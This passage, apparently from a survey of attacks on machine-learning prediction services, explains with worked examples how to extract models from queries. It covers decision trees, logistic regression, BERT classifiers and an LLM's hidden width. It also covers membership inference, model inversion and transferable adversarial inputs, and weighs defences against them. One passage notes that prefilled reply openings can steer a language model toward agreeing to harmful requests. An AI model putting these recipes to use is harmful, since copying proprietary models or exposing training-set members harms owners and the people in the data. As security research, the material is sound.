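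None of this helps a customer who doubts the official API itself. Comparing saved replies with later ones may reveal that the model has changed, but the customer has no independent evidence of what the owner was serving originally. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most promising solution. These are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed record of the software and weights they are running. In their trial on an Nvidia H100 chip with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. The host would still need to offer the service, and someone would need to publish a fingerprint of the genuine weights to check the record against.

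## Which queries the service accepts

A service checks each query before the model computes anything. It first checks the input's form, then fills any gaps and converts the values. A few services also test whether the input resembles normal data. Most of these checks keep the service reliable or limit its costs. They were not designed to stop an extractor (someone trying to copy the model), and some of them help extractors.

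### From format checks to preprocessing

The service checks types first, because a model that takes a number for age cannot process the word "blue". This check hardly hinders someone trying to extract the model, since customers have to know the rules to follow them. Tramèr and colleagues found the number of fields, their types and their ranges in BigML's public gallery. A program can use such a list to generate thousands of valid queries.

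Range checks reject values, such as an age of 4,000, for which the model would give absurd answers. They can also limit cost. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lets a customer request between 1 and 128 alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them. The published limits help an extractor by giving the two ends of the interval to search.

Missing fields are a harder choice for the owner. A hospital may want a prediction for a patient who has not had every test, so a service that insists on complete records loses honest customers. But blanks let an extractor isolate parts of the model. Suppose the model computes

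s = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + β,

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are learned weights and β is a learned constant. In 2016 Amazon's service replaced blanks with zeros. If a customer filled in field j alone, everything else dropped out and s was w_jx_j + β, which made the weights much easier to work out.

Length limits mostly serve to cap the cost of a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request may produce up to 128,000 output tokens at $40 per million, so the longest possible reply costs $5.12. A generous limit also lets an extractor pack many questions into one request, so an owner trying to slow copying must count tokens as well as requests.

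Preprocessing converts queries that pass these checks into the model's inputs. Amazon sorted numbers into bins but did not publish the bins' edges. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges by varying one field at a time and noting where the output changed, which meant the value had crossed into another bin. For a model with two fields, finding the edges and then the weights took 278 queries. The edges also reveal facts about the training data. For example, if age has two bins, each holds half of the data, so the edge between them is the median age.

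### Copying a decision tree one field at a time

Each chain of questions in a decision tree ends at a leaf, which has a fixed label and confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues used the label and score together as an identifier for the leaf. Take a small tree for loan applications, with income in thousands:

| Condition | Reply |
|---|---|
| Income of 40 or less | refuse, 0.91 |
| Income above 40, owns a home | approve, 0.88 |
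| Income above 40, does not own a home | approve, 0.67 |

The extractor knows only that income is a whole number from 0 to 100 and that home ownership is yes or no. A first application, with an income of 70 and a home, gets "approve, 0.88". The extractor then tries both ends of the income range, keeping home ownership at "yes". An income of 100 gets the same reply, but 0 gets "refuse, 0.91", so the tree must test income somewhere. Repeatedly halving the interval finds the change, between 40 and 41, in at most seven queries. The extractor then puts income back to 70, changes home ownership to "no", and gets "approve, 0.67". This reply comes from a new leaf, so the extractor now has all the conditions for the first leaf.

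The extractor then repeats the procedure from each new leaf. At an income of 40, home ownership makes no difference, so low income alone leads to refusal. At an income of 70 without a home, the income search arrives at 40 again. The extractor finds no other leaves, so it has the whole tree after three income searches.

Incomplete queries make this faster by exposing the tree from the top down. When BigML's trees reached a question about a blank field, they stopped and returned the label and score stored at that point. A blank application might return "approve, 0.55", which identifies the top of the tree. Filling in only home ownership leaves the reply unchanged, while filling in only an income of 70 gives "approve, 0.78", so the first question must be about income. One search finds the threshold, which is 40. The extractor then adds home ownership on each side of the threshold. Above 40,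 the score is 0.88 or 0.67 depending on home ownership, and at 40 or below nothing changes. This takes one income search instead of three. BigML's replies also named the field where the tree had stopped, so the extractor didn't have to test each one.

Tramèr and colleagues tried both versions on trees that BigML's users had made public. The figures for five of them are as follows.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries, all complete | Queries, some incomplete |
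|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 1,150 |
| Steak Survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 4,013 |
| Email Spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 21,808 |
| Bitcoin Price | 155 | 155 | 31,956 | 7,390 |
| IRS Tax Patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 29,609 |

Copying the German Credit tree, which predicts loan risk, from BigML's live service took 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes. The Steak Survey tree, which predicts how people like their steak cooked, took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on 100% of the inputs tested. Using incomplete queries reduced the number of queries by a third for German Credit and by 77% for the Bitcoin tree.

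Steak Survey is the exception, because its 193 leaves share only 28 identifiers. If changing one field moves the input to another leaf with the same label and score, the extractor cannot detect the move and misses the split between the two leaves. With complete queries, the attack therefore stopped early, and the copy agreed with the original on only 92.45% of test inputs. Allowing incomplete queries let the attack find the rest of the tree, though it took more queries. It also raised agreement on real e-mails for the spam tree from 87.20% to 99.70%.

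If the owner had refused incomplete queries, copying the German Credit model would have taken about 50% more queries, but the copy would have been just as exact. The attack depends much more on the confidence score than on incomplete queries. Stricter checks on each query would add little, since every query in the attack can be a plausible loan application.

### Queries made of random words

A service that accepts text has even less to check, because almost any string is valid. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* that an extractor with no training data for the task could copy a text classifier without writing a meaningful sentence. They built their own targets by fine-tuning BERT, a language model whose parameters Google had published, and treated each target as a black box.

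For sentiment classification, each query was a string of words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary. Tasks with two-part inputs needed a little more structure. In one, the model judged whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The program made the second sentence by copying the first random string and replacing three of its words. For question answering, the program generated a random paragraph, drew some words from it, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. The extractor then fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT on the replies.

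The sentiment copy scored 90.1% on real sentences, against 93.1% for the original, after 67,349 queries that would have cost about $62. On the sentence-pair task, the copy scored 76.3% against 85.8%, for about $388. Question answering is scored by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The copy reached 79.1 against 90.6, for about $115, and ten times as many queries raised its score to 85.8. Querying with random words failed completely on a fourth task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage.

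The copies worked because they started from BERT, which was already trained on English text, so they had to learn only the task from the queries. When Krishna and colleagues trained a question-answering network without this pretraining, it scored no higher than 55.9 with random queries, although the same network reached 79.5 when trained on real questions with the target's answers. The copies imitated their targets fairly well on real inputs but less well on artificial ones. The sentiment copy gave the same label as the original for 92.8% of real sentences. In question answering, the F1 overlap between the copy's answers and the target's was 78.1 for real questions but only 50.5 for new random ones.

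A service can often recognise nonsense queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector on the target's internal values for real and artificial inputs, and had the service return a random answer whenever the detector flagged a query. The detector classified over 99% of examples correctly in tests with random words, but 87.4% on the sentence-pair task when the fake queries were real sentences with the words shuffled. They also tried a target that could reply "no answer". It gave that reply to 97.2% of random questions but only 78.6% of made-up questions about real Wikipedia paragraphs, and an extractor can discard such replies. Neither defence helps much when real queries are easy to collect, as they are for sentiment analysis, where any website with reviews can supply them.

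### Refusing inputs unlike normal data

The general version of this defence looks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the owner trained the model. A simple test uses the model's own confidence. If the highest probability it gives to any label is above a threshold τ, the service treats the input as normal:

accept x if maxᵢ fᵢ(x) > τ.

A classifier of dog breeds will often spread its probability over many breeds when it receives a picture of a cat, so a service can use this uncertainty to spot suspicious queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, improved this test by training the model to be unsure about unfamiliar images. Their service then gave deliberately wrong answers to suspicious queries, which lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and the service's own accuracy on normal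 inputs by less than 0.5%. These figures understate the harm to an honest customer with an unusual picture, who can get a wrong answer without the warning that a refusal would give.

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues put a separate filter in front of the model. They trained it to distinguish the owner's images from 90,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, because a leading attack at the time used such photographs as queries. They tested the filter on five image classifiers.

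| Classifier's task | Extraction queries caught | Honest queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% |
| Eye disease | 99% | 99% |
| Animals and vehicles | 96% | 96% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% |
| 256 everyday categories | 63% | 56% |

The results were almost the same when the extractor used a different public collection that the filter had not seen. But a filter that accepts 93% of honest queries would still refuse 70,000 a day at a service that receives a million. The filter was useless on the last classifier because that model recognised many of the things that appear in ImageNet, so the extractor's photographs looked like a customer's.

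This weakness is built into the approach. Let P be the distribution of honest queries and Q that of the extractor's. For any test that looks at one query at a time,

(share of extraction queries caught) − (share of honest queries refused) ≤ ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. If the extractor sends the same kinds of input as everybody else, the right-hand side is zero. A test that refuses 1% of honest queries will then catch at most 1% of the extractor's, however cleverly the owner designs it. Atli and colleagues concluded that an extractor who knows the task and can collect suitable unlabelled data is practically undetectable in this way.

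Data similar to a model's training data have become easier to find. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, point out that owners now train large models on huge amounts of varied public data, and that extractors may have similar collections. The assumption that extraction queries look unusual is therefore becoming less safe. But queries that differed considerably from the training data also recovered useful behaviour in experiments reported in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), so an extractor can use whichever kind the service accepts. Newer detectors instead look for patterns across many queries, either within one account, as in *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), or over a window of traffic, as in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026).

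### Settings in language-model requests

A general-purpose language model has no narrow range of normal inputs, since customers send it computer code, poems and badly scanned invoices. Its owner can still check what a request is about. OpenAI lets customers use a moderation model to score or block inputs and outputs. Anthropic uses classifiers to decline requests in set categories, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The settings sent with a prompt can also reveal things about the model that ordinary text would not, and both companies now accept fewer of these settings on their newest models.

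**Logit bias** adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before the service draws the next one. A customer can use it to ban a word, or to get only "yes" or "no" from a model by raising those two tokens far above the rest. An extractor can raise an obscure token until it is among the few whose probabilities the service reports. Carlini and colleagues used this method to get scores that the interface would otherwise have hidden. As of late 2026, OpenAI still documents logit bias but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Probabilities have become harder to get. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs, although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

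**Sampling settings.** The service divides every logit by the temperature, T, before the softmax step. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Another setting, top_p, limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. Customers use low values for work such as copying figures out of invoices, and higher ones for variety.

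An extractor can use a low temperature to remove most of the randomness from the replies, which makes it easier to compare a copy with the original. The extractor can instead use the randomness to estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times, even if the service reports no probabilities. If the true probability is 0.5, the token's share among 128 replies estimates it with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 128), or about 4.4 percentage points.

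Both companies have restricted these settings. In August 2025, customers of Claude Opus 4.1 could set temperature or top_p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Claude Fable 5.1 accepted only the default value of each, according to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many providers. Anthropic now tells customers of Fable 5.2 to leave both out. LiteLLM also reports that OpenAI rejects the temperature setting on GPT-6 Astra.

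**Pre-written openings.** Some interfaces let the customer write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Programmers used this to get cleanly formatted data, for example by supplying the opening bracket. It also gives an outsider unusual control. The probability of a reply y₁, …, yₙ to a prompt x is

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Normally, an outsider sees the model continue only from its own words. If the outsider writes the opening of the reply, they can see how the model continues from a beginning it would hardly ever have produced, such as cheerful agreement to a harmful request. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for these pre-written openings, and Anthropic recommends written instructions instead. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects requests that force it to call a particular tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine.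 OpenAI's documentation still includes the option to force a particular tool call.

These limits may exist simply because Fable 5.2 can always reason before it answers, and an answer that the customer has already begun leaves no natural place for that reasoning. Anthropic's guide does not give security as the reason for the limits.

**Edited history.** When the customer's program sends the whole conversation with each request, it can change what was said earlier. Customers can use this to shorten a long conversation, remove a mistake or insert examples of good answers. An outsider can also attribute statements to the model that it never made and test how it continues from them. Fable 5.2 returns an error if the program changes earlier messages, instructions or tools and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. The customer can still make these changes by removing that reasoning,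 but the model then continues without it.

These restrictions make it harder to measure the model precisely, but they do little to stop an extractor who sends ordinary prompts and trains on the returned text, since that requires no special settings.

**Fine-tuning.** The customer submits a file of training examples, and the service has to judge the whole file as well as each entry. A company might want a model that sorts complaints by its own categories or writes in its house style. An extractor could train the hosted model to answer in the form most useful for training a copy, or to answer questions it would otherwise refuse. The owner can screen the examples and test the fine-tuned model before releasing it to the customer. But each example may look harmless on its own, and the combined effect is hard to predict from reading the file.

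## What labels and confidence scores give away

A classifier's confidence score is computed from the model's parameters. Someone who knows the formula and has enough scores can solve for the parameters. For the simplest classifiers, this takes only school algebra.

### Solving for the parameters

A logistic regression with d inputs turns its weighted sum into a probability as follows:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)).

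Here w·x is the sum of the inputs x times their weights w, and β is the learned constant. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds, which equal e^(w·x + β). Taking logarithms removes the exponential:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β.

The extractor chose x and can read p in the reply, so only w and β are unknown. Each reply gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as none of the equations follows from the others. A model with ten inputs takes eleven queries, regardless of the size of its training set.

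Three queries are enough to recover a model with w = (2, −1) and β = 0.5. The query (0, 0) returns 0.6225, whose log-odds are 0.5, so β = 0.5. The query (1, 0) returns 0.9241, whose log-odds are 2.5, and subtracting β gives a first weight of 2. The query (0, 1) returns 0.3775, whose log-odds are −0.5, and subtracting β gives a second weight of −1.

An owner might try rounding the scores:

| Scores returned | Three replies | First weight | Second weight | β |
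|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimals | 0.6225, 0.9241, 0.3775 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| Two decimals | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 1.95 | −0.98 | 0.49 |
| One decimal | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.79 | −0.81 | 0.41 |

All three numbers in the one-decimal copy have shrunk by roughly similar proportions, so the line between the two labels has hardly moved. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the copy and the original give different labels for only about 1.5% of points.

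Rounding distorts the log-odds more when scores are close to 0 or 1. An error of 0.005 changes the log-odds by about 0.02 at a score of 0.5, but by about 0.25 at 0.98. An extractor can avoid much of this error by choosing queries that score near 0.5, or by sending more than d + 1 queries and finding the weights that best fit the returned scores.

### Larger models and real services

Tramèr and colleagues used equation solving to copy models they had trained on Amazon's service. Their Digits model sorted images of handwritten numerals into ten classes, using 64 inputs per image. Each class had 64 weights and a constant, making 650 unknowns in total, and the attack used 650 queries. It took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input tested. The logistic regression mentioned earlier, a model called Adult that predicted income from census data, took 1,485 queries,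 including those used to find the edges of Amazon's bins.

With more than two classes, a softmax layer computes the probabilities, and a similar trick works on the ratio of any two of them:

ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (βᵢ − βⱼ).

With exact scores, 65 queries would therefore have been enough in principle for Digits. Instead of solving the equations directly, Tramèr and colleagues adjusted the copy's parameters until its probabilities matched the replies. This uses more queries than necessary, but it also works on neural networks, whose equations can't be solved directly.

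In a test of this method on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters, 2,225 queries produced a copy that gave the same label as the original on 98.68% of test inputs. Doubling the number of queries raised this to 99.89%, and 11,125 queries raised it to 99.96%. Fitting a network is less dependable than fitting a logistic regression, because it can stop at wrong parameters that no small adjustment improves. The number of queries needed also grows with the number of parameters, so the method is impractical for a network with billions of them.

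Rounding the confidence scores gave only limited protection. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the attack on softmax models with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, while rounding to two or three weakened the attack but left it far more effective than their best attack using labels alone. Rounding worked better against the attack on decision trees, because that attack relies on different leaves having different scores.

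### Copying a model from its labels

Without scores, an extractor can look for the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. In the example above, the boundary is where 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0. The extractor finds that (0, 0) is positive and (−1, 0) is negative. Halving the interval repeatedly, as in the attack on decision trees, leads to (−0.25, 0). A similar search between (0, 0) and (0, 1) closes in on (0, 0.5). Putting these two points into w·x + β = 0 gives

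w₁ = 4β and w₂ = −2β.

Since (0, 0) is positive, β must be positive. The labels cannot determine its size, because doubling all three numbers leaves every label unchanged. The extractor can therefore copy the classifier's decisions exactly but not its confidence. The searches also take many queries. Ten halvings locate a crossing to about a thousandth of the original interval, and the extractor needs a crossing for each input.

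Lowd and Meek published this method in 2005 as a way of studying spam filters. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. A less exact method needed 827 to reach 99% agreement with the original model. It trains a rough copy on random queries, queries the service on the inputs where the copy is least certain, and retrains the copy on the results.

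For models with several classes, retraining took about 100 times as many queries as equation solving. The largest model, Digits, needed 65,000 queries, which would have cost $6.50 at Amazon's price. For small neural networks, an average of 108,200 queries gave 99.16% agreement on test inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would save an extractor any money. Removing the scores raised the cost of copying a simple model from cents to dollars, which does little to protect a valuable model.

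Cryptographers have since tried to copy neural networks exactly from labels alone. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported the first practical attacks that recover a functionally equivalent network this way, but the attacks required too much computation for networks with many neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) then described an attack that runs in polynomial time, so the computation grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially.

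Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), however, found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop these attacks. The attacks work on networks whose neurons output zero until their input passes a threshold, and they learn about a neuron by finding inputs at which it switches on or off. If a neuron is almost always on, finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder in deeper layers. They propose a partial workaround that recovers the missing parameters from later layers. For large networks, hiding the confidence scores still makes an exact copy very difficult, although an approximate copy is much easier.

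### Membership inference

Scores can also reveal facts about the training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether the owner trained the model on it. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, an attacker who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has HIV.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) developed the standard method. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, but the attacker does not know how large the difference should be. The attacker therefore trains several "shadow" models on the same service, using similar data. Having chosen the shadow models' training records, the attacker can compare the models' scores for those records with their scores for others. The attacker then trains a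 classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the target model's scores.

The researchers tested the attack on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping histories to sort shoppers into 100 types. Half of the test records came from the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the median shopper type, the attack's precision (the share of records it identified as members that were members) was 94% at Google and 74% at Amazon. It also found nearly all the members. Overall precision at Google was still 90% when the shadow models were trained on invented records, which the researchers generated by querying the target until it gave a confident answer.

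These models were easy targets. Google's classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones, a sign of severe overfitting, or learning the training examples instead of general patterns. When the same histories were sorted into only two types of shopper, the attack's precision fell to 50.5%. The attack also did little better than chance on census records and handwritten digits, where the models were nearly as accurate on new data as on their training data.

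Shokri and colleagues also tested whether returning less information would help. They used neural networks of their own, with these results:

| Output returned | Attack accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 92% | 83% |
| Three highest scores | 92% | 83% |
| All scores, to one decimal | 89% | 81% |
| Label and its score | 89% | 82% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

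Only removing the scores made much difference. Even then, an attacker can guess that a record is a member whenever the label is correct. This simple attack has an accuracy of

½ + ½ × (accuracy on training data − accuracy on new data).

For Google's shopping model it comes to about 67%.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) describes a better attack, based on a record's distance from the decision boundary. In logistic regression, this distance is the input's log-odds divided by the length of w. In the earlier example that length is √5, so the point (1, 0), with log-odds of 2.5, lies 1.12 from the boundary, and (0, 0) lies 0.22 from it. An attacker who measures the distance using labels therefore learns how confident the model is, up to a constant factor. Choquette-Choo and colleagues guessed that this would hold approximately for neural networks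 too. Their attack searches for the smallest change to a record that alters its label, and treats records that need a large change as members.

The label-only attack did at least as well as an attack that used the scores. It also defeated MemGuard, a defence that adds misleading noise to scores but leaves the labels alone. It needed many queries, as many as 10,000 for one record in some tests. A version that needed fewer queries shifted or rotated an image slightly and counted how often the label stayed correct, but it was less accurate. All of these experiments used small training sets and overfitted models, and the attacks became weaker as the training sets grew.

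Average accuracy also makes label-only attacks look more useful than they are. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that earlier attacks of this kind failed when the attacker could tolerate very few false alarms. The attack it introduced did much better, but it requires the attacker to slip records into the training data, which most customers of a prediction service cannot do.

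False alarms matter because most candidates are usually not members. If a share q of them are, the precision of an attack is

q × TPR / (q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of members it finds and FPR the share of non-members it wrongly flags. On one set of images, Shokri and colleagues' attack had a TPR of 99% and an FPR of about 3%. Its precision was 97% when half of the candidates were members, but it would be 78% if only a tenth were.

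*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) applied this correction to 13 well-known attacks on classifiers, in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Only 16 combinations met its standard for reliability, a precision of at least 95% when a tenth of the candidates are members. No attack was both reliable and computationally practical against a model that was competitive and not overfitted. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, was reliable on most datasets, but it needs 32 to 256 extra models and found only 2.2% of the members in one image collection.

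Jebreel and colleagues conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They are probably right about well-trained classifiers, but their standard is strict, since an insurer might well act on a 78% chance that an applicant had attended an addiction clinic. Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership proves little unless the training data cover a whole population, in which case everyone is already known to be a member. This argument is about inferring some further attribute from a record, so it is weaker where membership is itself the secret, as at the clinic.

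Language models seem harder to attack. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run LiRA on language models with up to a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Under typical training conditions, AUC stayed below 0.7. Repetition increased the risk. Training one model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

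Their attack uses the probability that the model assigns to a text, which many services now hide. Attackers who see only the generated text need a substitute. PETAL, a method described in *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), uses the similarity in meaning between the words the model generates and those in the actual text. But a low AUC does not rule out leaks of training data. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and the extraction of training text, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites work in which repeated prompting made models reproduce training examples directly.

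Owners can also reduce the leak during training, which protects members of the training set whatever the interface returns. The strongest method is differential privacy, which adds noise so that including any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. This factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best image classifiers in a 2022 comparison reached only 60% accuracy at ε of about 1, and needed ε of about 8 to exceed 80%. Accuracy without differential privacy was above 99%.

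Modi and colleagues add a filter that drops suspicious records during training. In their tests, it reduced the measurable leak to almost nothing in some settings, with little loss of accuracy and no weakening of the formal guarantee. They caution that the tests measure resistance only to known attacks.

### Reconstructing faces and digits

Model inversion uses confidence scores to search for the input that scores highest for a chosen class. If each class is a person, the result can be a recognisable face. An earlier attack on a face classifier with 40 people took about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 in total. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the classifier with 41,216 queries and then searched on the copy, which required no further queries to the original. The faces looked the same as those obtained from the original model.

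In kernel logistic regression, training examples are part of the model, so extracting the model reveals them without a separate step. Researchers solved the equations for one such model and recovered images of the handwritten digits it was trained on.

### Misleading inputs made on a surrogate

A surrogate can also help an attacker to fool the original. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. A simple recipe, the fast gradient sign method, changes every input by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. (This ε has nothing to do with the one in differential privacy.)

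In the logistic regression example, the point (0, 0) is positive, with log-odds of 0.5. Lowering the first input by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 reduces the log-odds by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6, to −0.1, which makes the label negative. With hundreds of pixels, many small changes add up in the same way. This method uses only the signs of the weights, and the crude copy made from one-decimal scores has the right signs, so it produces the same misleading input as the original.

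Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on digit classifiers they had trained at Amazon and Google. They began by sending 100 images to the service and used only the labels it returned, not the scores. After training a surrogate on these labels, they used its gradients to make a shifted version of each image, had the service label the new images, and retrained the surrogate. Each round doubled the number of images, so three rounds took 800 queries in total. They then altered 10,000 test images to fool the surrogate and sent them to the services.

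Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the images altered using a logistic regression surrogate, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. Both had classified about 92% of the unaltered images correctly. The alterations were large, since each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a person could still read the digits. Training Google's model on altered images as well did not help. The retrained model misclassified 94.2% of the images produced with a new surrogate.

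The surrogates did not have to be accurate. In related tests on the researchers' own classifiers, neural-network surrogates mostly matched 77% to 83% of the original's labels, a poor result for someone who wanted a free substitute. Hiding or rounding scores therefore does little to stop this attack.

An attacker can also prepare the input without querying the target, as in the attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 described earlier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this case, and *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested it on Baidu's commercial image-recognition service, which distinguishes more than 100,000 categories. The researchers altered 60 images using a public model, Inception-v3, and their method fooled the service more often than the earlier methods they compared it with, by at least 5%. The test was small, but it shows that such images can transfer to a commercial service.

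The choice of surrogate affects how well an attack transfers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors, using adversarial images made on one detector to attack the other. The attacks transferred better when the two detectors shared a basic network design or training data, though which of these mattered more depended on the attack. An owner who tests a detector against only one surrogate may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. The paper also found that attacks could transfer between less similar detectors, so keeping the design and training data secret is not enough to make a detector robust.

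An attacker does not need an especially robust surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examined 68 image classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs and found no consistent relationship between how robust a surrogate was and how well adversarial images made with it fooled other models.

### What honest customers lose

Tramèr and colleagues note that any restriction must leave the service useful for honest applications. An app that sorts holiday photographs may need only labels, but a customer who has to weigh costs or decide which cases to check by hand needs the scores.

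Suppose a bank uses a fraud classifier on payments of $10,000, and checking a payment costs $10. A payment with a 0.4% probability of fraud has an expected loss of $40, so it is worth checking. If the probability is 0.04%, the expected loss is $4, which is less than the cost of the check. Rounded to two decimals, both scores are 0.00, so the bank cannot tell which payment to check. Four decimals would preserve the difference, but rounding to four decimals did not hinder equation solving at all.

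If the service returns only labels, both payments are labelled "legitimate". The owner has in effect chosen the threshold for every customer, even though mistakes have very different consequences for a hospital screening for cancer and a shop recommending shoes. Customers also cannot rank cases, combine the model's estimate with other evidence, or check whether events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time.

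These losses are easy to miss in studies of defences. Shokri and colleagues report that removing the scores left their models' accuracy unchanged, but accuracy measures only whether the label is right. A customer who badly needed the missing scores could estimate some of them by searching for the decision boundary, but this would take many extra queries and look to the owner much like an attempt to extract the model.

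## What token probabilities and response times show about a language model

Large language models have too many parameters to recover with the equation solving that worked on small classifiers. But their last step is linear, which leaves a pattern in the token scores that an outsider can use to work out the model's width, the number h of values in its hidden state. Response times reveal other facts, including some about other customers' prompts.

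### Why logits reveal the width

The last layer computes the logits as z = W·g, where g is the hidden state. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each of the h hidden dimensions, so every logit is a weighted sum of the same h numbers.

Take a model with four tokens and two hidden dimensions:

| Token | Weight on g₁ | Weight on g₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
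| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | −1 |

A hidden state of (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and a hidden state of (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). Every other output is some combination of these two. If an outsider sees logits of 2 for A and 3 for B, the other two must be 5 and 1, because

2 × (1, 0, 1, 2) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, 1).

No prompt can produce (2, 3, 5, 4), for example.

The outsider can discover this without knowing W by collecting outputs one at a time and checking whether each new one is a combination of the earlier ones. In the toy model, every output after the first two is a combination of those two, so the width is two. A real model might have 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Its first 4,096 outputs will almost always be independent, and every later one will be a combination of those.

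Logprobs work too, although each prompt's logprobs differ from its logits by an unknown constant. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove the constant by subtracting the average over the vocabulary from each logprob. For example, the logits (2, 3, 5, 1) average 2.75, and subtracting that leaves (−0.75, 0.25, 2.25, −1.75). The corresponding logprobs give the same numbers after their own average is subtracted. The vectors produced this way still lie in a space of at most h dimensions.

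### Recovering the last layer

Because of rounding errors, no real output is an exact combination of others. Carlini and colleagues therefore put more than h outputs into one matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction. About h of these values are large, and the rest reflect only rounding. The large values end where the ratio between one value and the next is greatest.

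They first tried this on open models whose width they could check. With Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of large singular values grew with each query until it reached about 2,048, then stopped. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because that model's hidden states vary in only 757 dimensions.

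The same calculation yields W·G rather than W itself, where G is an unknown h × h matrix that no number of further queries can determine completely. Suppose the outsider to the toy model had collected the outputs (1, 1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 0, 3). Using these as the two columns gives a different table of weights, but 2.5 times the first minus 0.5 times the second is again (2, 3, 5, 1), and both tables account for every possible output.

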